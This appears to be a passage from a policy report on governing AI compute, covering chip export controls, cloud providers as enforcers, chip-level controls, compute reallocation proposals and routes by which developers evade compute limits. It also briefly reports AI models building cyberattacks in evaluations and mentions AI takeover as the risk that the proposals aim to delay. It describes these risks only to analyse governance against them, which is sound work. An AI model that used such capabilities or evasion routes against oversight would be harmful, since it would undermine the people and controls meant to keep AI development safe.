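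The number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 H200s. Nvidia may have sold the rest in earlier quarters or not yet counted them as sold, or the reported number may be too high. Even a third of it would matter to developers who say they are short of chips.

Beijing wants to reduce its dependence on American technology, and developers that can buy Nvidia's H200 chips have less reason to put up with Huawei's software. But restricting those purchases hurts developers, who need computing power now. It also makes the effect of American policy harder to measure, because a delay to a Chinese model in 2027 could be due to Washington's 2022 export controls or to a decision Beijing made in 2026.

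### Do controls slow rivals or create them?

McGuire (2025), who worked on technology controls at the White House, told a House subcommittee that controls on chips and chipmaking tools are among the most powerful instruments America has in its competition with China. The Dutch refusal to license the export of ASML's EUV machines to China is probably the best example. CSIS thinks it should in principle prevent China from making two- and three-nanometre chips, the two most advanced generations. SMIC, China's leading foundry, has to make its best chips with older machines that print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and ruins more chips.

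Castellano (2026) takes the opposing view in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, arguing that the controls may have given Huawei and Cambricon guaranteed customers, which subsidies never could. Nvidia's greatest advantage is that so much AI software already runs on its chips, and that advantage weakens as programmers in China write more software for Huawei's. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has called the controls a failure, though his company has money at stake.

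Export controls could increase Huawei's sales and still leave Chinese developers with fewer chips overall. As an invented example, suppose that without controls developers would import the equivalent of 2 million H100s a year and buy another 200,000 from Huawei, while with controls they import 500,000 and buy 600,000 from Huawei. Huawei's sales triple, but developers get 1.1 million chips instead of 2.2 million. Huawei would have to sell them 1.7 million to make up the difference. To show that the controls have failed, critics would therefore need to show that developers' total supply has caught up with what it would have been without controls, or soon will, and not only that Huawei's output has risen.

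Nobody can directly observe the chip supply China would have had without the controls. China was also trying to replace foreign chips well before the controls began, with a national plan dating from 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to the controls progress that subsidies were already producing.

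A better test would compare technologies Washington restricted with similar ones it did not restrict, all under the same Chinese industrial policy. If controls speed up substitution, Chinese firms should close the gap with foreign leaders faster in AI processors and advanced memory than in older chips they could always import. The comparison would still be imperfect, because Washington restricted the technologies hardest to copy. Researchers could partly correct for this by measuring how fast each gap was closing before October 2022.

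The 2025 reversals offer a smaller test of whether American bans are the main reason Chinese companies buy domestic chips. If they are, demand for those chips should have weakened when H20 sales resumed. Instead, Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20, and did much the same with the H200. This suggests that by 2025 the switch to domestic chips no longer depended on whether American law allowed a particular sale. Earlier bans may have persuaded Beijing to discourage these purchases, in which case lifting the bans now would not undo the effect.

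Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that had not yet made a working chip, and that the government wanted it to make one by 2028. If the next few years of AI development matter most, a delay until 2028 or 2030 may justify a stronger Huawei afterwards, but the tradeoff looks worse over a longer period.

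### Chips and safety conduct

There is no clear case of a chip shortage making a Chinese developer more careful. The shortage has affected how large Chinese developers' models are, when they are released and how many customers the developers can serve, but it has not visibly affected how they test models for dangerous abilities or whether they publish the weights.

Z.ai comes closest to a test of whether restricting access to American technology makes a developer more cautious. In January 2025 the US government put the company, then known as Zhipu, on a trade blacklist that left it with less access to that technology than most Chinese developers had. Before that, it had published the weights of smaller models but not those of its flagship, GLM-4. In July 2025 it published the weights of its new flagship, GLM-4.5, and it has continued with later models, including GLM-5.3, which built attacks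 on Firefox. The blacklist did not make Z.ai more cautious, but it probably did not cause the change either, because DeepSeek's success with open weights in January 2025 led several Chinese companies to publish theirs.

A shortage of chips may encourage developers to publish their models' weights. A company that can't serve every customer from its own data centres can still gain users and influence if customers run the model on their own hardware.

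The controls were not designed to improve safety practices. To get an H200 licence, the seller must have the chip's speed tested and describe how the buyer will screen remote users and secure the building. None of these conditions covers what the buyer's models can do, whether anyone has tested them or what happens to the weights. BIS could add such a condition, since it already asks about the buyer's own customers. Chinese developers would have reason to accept it only if they wanted the chips badly and Beijing allowed the imports.

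## Control through data centres and cloud providers

American developers don't need an export licence to use Nvidia's best chips at home, so export controls on China barely limit them. But developers train and run frontier models in data centres that a government can find, mostly on machines owned by other companies. Whoever controls those machines could cut a developer off or restrict it to certain kinds of work.

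### Why large clusters are easy to find and hard to move

Secretly training a model on 100,000 H100s would draw about 140 megawatts, including servers and cooling, which is roughly the average demand of 115,000 American homes. The electricity company would notice, and an infrared satellite image would show the heat. But as Koonin observed, outsiders can't tell from the building what is running inside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) also notes that nobody has published how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

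At the end of 2025, Anthropic used computing power equivalent to 1.19 million H100s. That many H100s in standard eight-chip servers would weigh about 19,000 tonnes, and moving them would require a site with well over a gigawatt of spare electricity. Building replacement capacity is also slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* finds that projects take longer to get from start to product launch as they require more compute.

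### How much Anthropic depends on its suppliers

Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. That total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports that the company had about $131 billion on hand in October.

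Kahn reports that at least $389.9 billion goes to four suppliers that also develop AI models: Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first and learn about its business from its orders (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). These three companies have also invested in Anthropic and buy its models.

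Anthropic is already paying extra because it lacks capacity. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5 billion on short-term compute, which costs significantly more than comparable capacity under a multi-year contract (Makhana Mornings, *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus*, 2026). Compute and infrastructure costs rose from 48% of revenue to 58%. This increase and a $2 billion charge for matching donations helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million. There is no sign, however, that the shortage changed how Anthropic tested its models.

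Anthropic and its suppliers depend on each other. A supplier that cut Anthropic off would lose one of the largest customers in the industry and damage its own investment. Chip sellers also have money at risk. Broadcom may provide up to $42 billion in financing for Anthropic's infrastructure. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) describes Broadcom as backstopping a chip purchase, which generally means covering losses if the buyer can't pay.

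### When suppliers changed developers' plans

To limit a developer, a supplier needs only a contract that lets it refuse service or another customer who will pay more, while a government needs a legal power and may have to defend it in court. Suppliers and investors have changed what a developer did in several documented cases.

The simplest case involved a shortage of chips. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Sam Altman said that the company was "out of GPUs", the type of chip it used. OpenAI offered the model first to subscribers paying $200 a month, and those paying $20 waited about a week for more chips to arrive.

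Contract terms have had longer-lasting effects. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, so OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to use machines elsewhere. Microsoft then exchanged exclusivity for a right of first refusal on new capacity, which it gave up later that year. Anthropic is trying to avoid a similar position by depending less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In about September 2026 it began signing leases for a scheme called Anthropic Direct, under which outside partners will provide and manage data centres, so it will still rely on other companies' facilities. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years.

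Investors can set conditions too. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring in October. It had already wanted to restructure, so SoftBank's condition probably affected the timing more than the decision.

Power companies control the electricity supply that data centres need, but developers can sometimes generate their own. When xAI opened its data centre in Memphis in 2024, the local utility could not at first supply enough electricity, so xAI installed gas turbines on the site.

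None of these suppliers was trying to make a model safer. Even in June 2026, when Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5, the government, not Amazon, stopped the model.

### What a cloud provider could do

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four public roles for companies that rent out compute. As securers, they would protect model weights and data centres from theft and sabotage. As record keepers, they would log who used how much compute and when. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and whether their computing matches what they have told regulators. As enforcers, they would limit or end service to customers who broke the rules.

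Other industries already screen customers for governments. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some of them, and banks look for money laundering. Cloud companies already hold much of the information they would need for similar screening because they bill customers for chip time.

There is a precedent for cloud providers acting as enforcers. In January 2021 Amazon suspended the social network Parler, saying that it had failed to remove violent posts. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore service, and Parler was offline for about a month until it found another host. But Amazon could lose Parler without any effect on its accounts, while it expects enormous payments from Anthropic. A legal duty on all suppliers would give Amazon the motive it lacks to cut off Anthropic, and would stop a rival from taking the business.

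### A know-your-customer check, step by step

A know-your-customer rule requires a business to find out who its customers are before and while it serves them. Suppose such a rule exists, developers also need a licence for any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and Norwick asks a cloud company for 20,000 H100s.

The cloud company first confirms that Norwick is a real business and establishes who owns it, who will run the project and what the project is for. It checks those names against government sanctions lists. Someone renting eight chips for a university project would not face most of these checks.

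Once Norwick starts work, the provider counts the chip-hours it uses. If the chips average 40% of their rated speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 35 million chip-hours. Norwick uses 480,000 a day, so it would reach the threshold after 73 days. The provider sends a warning on day 37, the halfway point, without having read any of Norwick's code.

The provider must also work out whether Norwick is training a model or serving customers, since only training needs a licence. Training tends to keep thousands of chips busy and exchanging data for weeks. Ansari cites research in which software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power use and network traffic. The customers in that research were not trying to hide anything, and researchers have not systematically tested the method on customers who are.

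The provider now asks for the licence, and Norwick doesn't have one. The provider reports this to the regulator, gives Norwick a deadline and suspends its access to the chips if it still has no licence by then. The provider could do all this with the records it keeps for billing and maintenance. It could not tell whether Norwick had run a particular safety test or used a forbidden dataset, because that would require access to Norwick's code and data.

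Norwick might try to avoid the count by dividing the work. Seferis and Fist's *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* argues that cloud providers could probably detect customers who split or modify jobs for this purpose. Detection is much harder when two providers each see half of the job, unless they share their records or a regulator combines those records.

The check is also weaker at Google, Meta and SpaceX, which own most of the machines their developers use. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover this internal use, but each company would then be checking itself.

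### Which duties exist

Most of these steps are still proposals, at least for American developers.

| Duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Refuse service to people and companies under US sanctions | Law |
| Get a licence to supply listed chips to a data centre that will provide significant compute to Chinese companies | Law since 19 November 2026 |
| Screen remote users of H200 chips sold to China | Condition of the export licence |
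| Verify the identity of all foreign cloud customers | Proposed in January 2024, apparently never finished |
| Report foreign customers who train highly capable models | Part of a 2023 executive order, since revoked |
| Identify domestic customers who use compute at frontier scale | Proposal |
| Verify developers' training reports and cut off violators | Proposal |

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to introduce the two rules on foreign customers. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A 2021 order still calls for identity checks on foreign customers but does not cover training reports. The duties in force therefore mainly serve to keep compute from foreign adversaries. They would not lead a cloud company to refuse service to OpenAI or Anthropic because a model was unsafe.

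### What the US government may order at home

No federal statute expressly lets an agency cap the compute a company uses for research or decide how it divides its machines between research and customers. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence, to make developers report large training runs, but requiring reports is a much smaller power than stopping the runs. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even to keep them running during the Korean War.

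Inspection raises separate problems. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask who would inspect how companies use their chips, how the inspectors would protect what they learned, and whether inspections would expose trade secrets. They cite Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI unlock a terrorist suspect's iPhone. The FBI found another way in before a court decided whether the government may force a company to help.

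The Supreme Court has also limited demands for business records. In 2015 it struck down a Los Angeles law that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because hotels had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker first. A law on cloud records would probably have to give providers a similar chance to object, though the process need not take long.

Congress could resolve much of this by passing a statute that creates the power and limits what inspectors may collect.

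### Whether an American developer could leave

Koonin argued that, unlike a bank, an AI company under strict supervision could move abroad. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argues that the president could use existing powers to stop such a move.

Shipping advanced chips out of the United States is an export even if the developer still owns them, so officials could require a licence and refuse to grant it. Smugglers move a few thousand chips at a time, whereas a frontier developer would have to move millions. If the developer left its chips behind, it would need new ones, and the US government could press manufacturers not to supply them.

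The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. After declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, the president can block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. A relocating company could hardly avoid such transactions, since it would have to rent buildings, open bank accounts and pay staff overseas. International banks that want to keep doing business in America would probably refuse it as a customer.

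This argument is strong against a developer that wants to take its hardware and money abroad. It is less certain for model weights, because the emergency law does not let the president restrict the export of "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked the Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. A developer could argue that weights are information, and the government could reply that they work more like a machine.

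Individual researchers could also leave with what they know, but they would start again without their former employer's chips. Redwood Research doubts they could keep up with the companies that stayed. The threat to relocate is therefore a weak argument against American regulation of the largest developers. This also means the government can stop a developer from leaving even if it cannot direct what the developer does at home.

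### Controls built into chips

Some proposals would build part of the enforcement into the hardware. Ansari reviewed 20 methods in April 2026 and rated how close each was to practical use. The table lists those most relevant to data centres, and two that need no changes to the chip.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider cuts off a customer | Usable now | The customer goes to another country or uses its own machines |
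| Inspectors visit the data centre | Usable now | Needs many staff and can't be continuous |
| Software checks a chip's location | Near-term | Someone could build equipment to fake the signals |
| Chip counts the operations it performs | Needs research and development | No working prototype that resists tampering |
| Chip stops unless someone renews its licence | Needs research and development | Other countries may refuse to depend on the licensor |
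| Chip limits its connections to other chips | Speculative | Newer ways of training need less communication |

A location check relies on no signal travelling faster than light. A trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of four milliseconds or less means that the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow reply does not prove smuggling, because networks are often slow, but a chip that never replies quickly warrants an in-person inspection. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

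Usage metering would count the operations a chip performs, so that a regulator could add up the total for a whole training run. H100s already have counters, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and the chip's owner can access them through its control software. A tamper-resistant version might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began in April 2026, meters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. They could spread faster if the world's computing capacity keeps doubling every nine months, because after 18 months new chips would provide about three-quarters of the total, though the older quarter would still have no meters.

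Remote locking would be the strongest control. The chip would need a new coded licence periodically and would slow down or stop without one. In one design, an unlicensed chip would run at 1% of its normal speed. A government could withdraw a developer's permission to use the chips without entering the data centre. Ansari considers this technically plausible but politically speculative, because few countries would buy chips that another government could switch off. The locking system would also be a tempting target for hackers.

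### Chip-security bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported advanced chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be a signal from the chip or a "periodic" audit at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill does not require surprise visits, so a smuggler could bring the chips back before the auditor arrived. That is a fair reading of "periodic", although the department could choose a stricter method.

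The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether signals would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nothing was in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

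The Act is one of three chip bills that lawmakers considered attaching to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Another, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Officials already presume they will refuse such sales, so the ban would mainly stop an administration from reversing that policy. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach all three bills. A senior House Republican released the defence bill's text on 8 December, and the House could vote within days, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*.

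These bills would make it harder to divert chips to China, but nothing their supporters have described would limit how an American developer uses chips in Texas.

### Dean and Larsen's plan to move compute away from research

A different kind of rule would let developers keep all their chips but limit how much of that computing power they could use to build more capable models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) sets out how a company could prove that it was complying.

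The company first logs every job on its machines. For a research job, it records the owner, the chip type, when the job ran, its code and data, and any further jobs it started. For customer traffic, it records the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether any of it is later used in training. The company also keeps transcripts unless it has promised the customer not to. It logs use by its own staff and AI agents as a separate category.

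Software and human reviewers then sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities. "Capabilities" work includes training better models, generating data for them and testing new algorithms. A job that improves both safety and capability counts as capabilities work, so a company cannot relabel its main research as safety. The company converts different chips into a common unit, estimates how many were idle, and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It also describes a random sample of the projects it says did not advance capabilities.

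*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that an independent auditor has to check that the jobs it can see are what the company claims, and that the company isn't running others where the auditor can't see. If Norwick has 100,000 chips, they provide 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. Suppose the log accounts for 31.2 million and Norwick reports the other 2.4 million, or 7%, as idle. The auditor could compare that figure with the cloud provider's billing and power records, and would also have to look for any machines Norwick had rented under another name.

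Dean and Larsen illustrate the reallocation with an invented company.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together give the fall in capabilities work from 66% to 20%. The starting point looks realistic for at least one company. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers, which would make serving customers about a fifth of the combined amount.

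Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even in that case, but this is an estimate for a system that has only been proposed. If the figure means 6% of all a company's compute, it would be about 105,000 H100s for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in less than six days at full rated speed. Auditors could still show that a company had made most of a 46-point cut, but they could not rule out a secret training run.

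The AI Futures Project, which published the plan, had suggested a way to avoid the sorting problem in August. Developers would have to devote perhaps 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to safety research, and they would have to publish the code and results of that research, with few exceptions. A company that used the research share to improve its models would pay for the work and give the results to its competitors.

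### What reallocation would change

If the government denied Norwick half of its 100,000 chips, the company could still choose how to use the rest. Before the cut, it used 66,000 chips for capabilities work. It could put 45,000 into that work afterwards by turning away customers and cutting its safety research, so losing half its chips would reduce capabilities work by less than a third. If the government instead left Norwick all 100,000 chips but limited capabilities work to 20% of them, the company could use 20,000 for that work and 80,000 for everything else, so the limit would control how it uses its chips as well as slow it down.

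Moving computing from research to customers would also cost a developer less than leaving the chips idle. Anthropic has been renting expensive short-term capacity to meet demand, and a developer in that position could sell much of the computing it took away from research. It would lose more in the longer term, because its models would improve more slowly than those of any competitor not covered by the rule.

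In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that it should be used to arrange something more durable. They are "not very confident" in any single detail.

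*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) suggests that freed compute may reduce risk more if it goes to safety research than if it goes to customers. Its economic model assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers this to 51% without delaying any new capability. None of the rules Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered it by more than one further percentage point. Dean and Larsen's example does nearly the opposite, giving customers 32 of the 46 freed points and other research only seven. Gan's percentages depend heavily on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk, a rate nobody has measured. Still, the model is a reason to set a minimum for compute used in safety work as well as a maximum for compute used in capabilities research.

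On 8 December 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27. From April 2027, the bill would cap the share of compute that the largest developers can use for frontier research, though it leaves the percentage blank. It would also make them wait for an unspecified period before using a new model to help with that research. Daily fines for each violation could reach $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

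Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27*, and have advised one of the groups sponsoring it, but they identify serious gaps. The limits do not cover models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations, so a company could do much of its research with those models. Each developer could also choose how to measure its own compute. Independent checks would not start until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and until then the regulator would have no power to audit the figures.

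## How developers could escape control of compute

SB 27 would not limit models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations, and developers can train more capable models below that threshold every year. Controls on compute work only if a dangerous model needs many chips and somebody can find those chips or refuse to supply them. A developer might spread out its chips to avoid notice, learn to use fewer, do most of its computing after regulators have stopped counting, or copy the work of a company that has already paid for the training. Some of these possibilities are much more serious objections to controlling compute than others, though critics often treat them as one.

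### Training in many places at once

Developers normally put their chips in one building because the chips in a training run exchange data constantly. Newer methods let groups of chips at different sites work separately for a while and then share compressed updates, which ordinary internet connections can carry. If each group were small enough, no site would draw much power or have to register with a regulator.

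Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated how far a well-funded developer could take distributed training. Rahman's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have proposed a treaty banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Each site in the simulation is limited to the equivalent of 16 H100s, the treaty's cap on unregistered hardware, and has a 100-megabit internet connection. The developer has up to two years, and inspectors are looking for it.

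| Threshold | Where it comes from | Hardware cost of passing it secretly | Ordinary run that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's proposed treaty | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

These costs leave out buildings, electricity and staff. The largest scattered run would also produce a model only as good as one from an ordinary run about a fifth the size, largely because small sites don't have enough memory for a bigger model.

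The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, well below the two higher thresholds, so the estimate for 10²⁶ extrapolates about two hundredfold. Rahman is confident that scattered training can pass the thresholds but much less sure what it would cost at the largest scales.

The two-year allowance is also generous, because a developer that trains for too long falls behind one that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. Rahman calculates the longest worthwhile run as one divided by the combined growth rate of all three. At recent rates, that is about four and a half months. It reaches two years only if a treaty has already slowed progress drastically. Fitting two years of training into four and a half months would take more than five times as much hardware.

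Rahman doubts that regulators could find such a network by looking for heat, electricity use or unusual internet traffic. Tracking the chips and the people who handle them is more promising. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 75,000 H100s, more than half the median estimate of all the AI chips smuggled to China in 2024, spread across some 4,700 sites. Anyone who bought, installed or repaired the chips could report the project. Rahman recommends a chip registry with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal chip exports. Rahman expects the registry and the rewards to work well against companies but less well against a government that runs the project itself.

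American developers have no reason to scatter their training across hidden hardware today. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so spending billions to avoid it would make no sense. The legal thresholds also count operations wherever they take place. A company that wants customers has to reveal that its model exists, and officials can then ask how it trained the model. Scattered training would matter much more under a treaty that banned large runs, or to a state that meant to keep its model secret. Even then, scattering would only help hide the chips, and obtaining them would be as hard as before.

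### Needing less compute each year

Better algorithms and better data let developers reach the same capability with less training compute. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, gives perhaps the best recent estimate of how fast this happens. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

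In an earlier study, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Even at that slower rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, after three years. A developer could then match that capability without reaching the EU threshold. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| Fall each year | Needed after one year | Needed after three years | Time to reach the EU threshold |
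|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| Tenfold | 10²⁵ | 10²³ | 1 year |
| Fiftyfold | 2 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

The range is wide because the data are poor. One common method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it, and see how quickly their training compute fell. With so few models, this can give ridiculous answers. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 200 million in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a median of about 10× a year with this method, but its individual results range from 2× to 400×, and it describes the method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually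 be 60× per Year* gets between 16× and 60× from similar data, depending on how it combines the results.

These figures all describe how few resources a developer needs to repeat something another model has already done. The next advance may still need more compute than anyone has used before, because the leading developers apply the same improved methods to many more chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year.

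Some improvements also help large runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was about six times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. The researchers attribute most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes of this kind. That conclusion is shaky because they extrapolated to 10²³ operations from experiments that stopped at 10¹⁸. If it is right, a developer with little compute can read about every new method and still gain less from them than a developer with more compute.

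A regulator could lower its compute threshold each year to keep covering the same capability, but it would then have to supervise more organisations, eventually including university laboratories. It could avoid this by keeping the threshold near the largest current training runs, but it would then miss models that would have counted as dangerous two years earlier.

### Compute that the thresholds miss

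Developers now get much of a model's ability after its first, general stage of training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Reasoning models also work through a problem at length before answering. Ranking models by training compute can therefore put a weaker model above a stronger one. GPT-5 is more capable than the older GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that it used less training compute, because OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model.

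The European and Californian laws count the compute used in later training, but regulators may have trouble checking the totals because developers publish very little about how much they use for it. Neither law counts the compute a model uses to answer questions.

Suppose Norwick trains a model of 100 billion weights with 10²⁴ operations. Producing one word fragment takes about two operations per weight, so an answer of 1,000 fragments takes about 2 × 10¹⁴. If Norwick lets the model work a hundred times longer on each hard question, a billion such answers take 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times as many as the training. None of these operations count towards a threshold, even if the extra work makes the model as capable as one above it.

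Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws built around pretraining would miss the gains from reinforcement learning and long answers, and that many more companies might reach the frontier if pretraining mattered less. The warning about the laws was sound, but no large group of new companies has reached the frontier. Reinforcement learning and long answers also need chips, and the companies that already had the most chips have kept buying more.

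If a model needs a lot of compute for every answer, somebody has to host it, which also gives governments another place to act. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to govern models while they are running, covering monitoring, verification and enforcement. One is to watch a model's written reasoning. For 15 of them, a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

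These methods depend on the cooperation of the company that runs the model. Ansari found none adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. A user who can retrain the model can remove controls inside it, though not those on the platform that hosts it. Reading people's requests is also much more intrusive than counting the chips in a training run, so a law requiring it would face stronger privacy objections.

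### Learning from another model's answers

Companies legitimately use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, to make cheaper versions of their own models. A rival that distills a company's model without permission benefits from that company's training run without having to buy the chips for it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused those companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, of making distillation the core of their development strategy.

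The agencies also accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. An order like the one that withdrew Fable 5 in June can prevent new copying while it lasts, but it can't retrieve answers a rival has already saved.

Some details of the advisory look wrong. The agencies list GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek had copied by mid-2025. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in portraying its competitors as imitators.

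Distillation also probably doesn't explain most of what Chinese developers have achieved. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho estimates that it can make a tenfold compute disadvantage several times smaller but probably can't remove it. Smaller copies are less capable. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 71.5% on a test of difficult science questions, while versions of Alibaba's Qwen trained on R1's answers scored 62.1% with 32 billion weights and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. A developer that wants strong reasoning also has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning. Ho notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if copying were enough.

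Developers can make it harder to copy their models through distillation by checking who their customers are, watching for suspicious accounts and reserving their best models for selected users. The agencies also suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected copyists. The legal response is still weak. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put any company on its trade blacklist for distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on it. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill that would have the federal standards agency write nonbinding guidance.

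Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, but the claim is plausible because a model's answers about programming contain no information about the separate filters that block questions on weapons. Even if the original developer followed every rule, the copy's developer is not subject to those rules.

### Weights that anyone can download

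Users of open-weight models don't have to train anything, and running the models can be very cheap. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute had several models attack a simulated company network and gave each attempt the same large allowance of text. One attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far than Opus 4.5, but no limit on chips could stop someone from making an attempt that costs so little.

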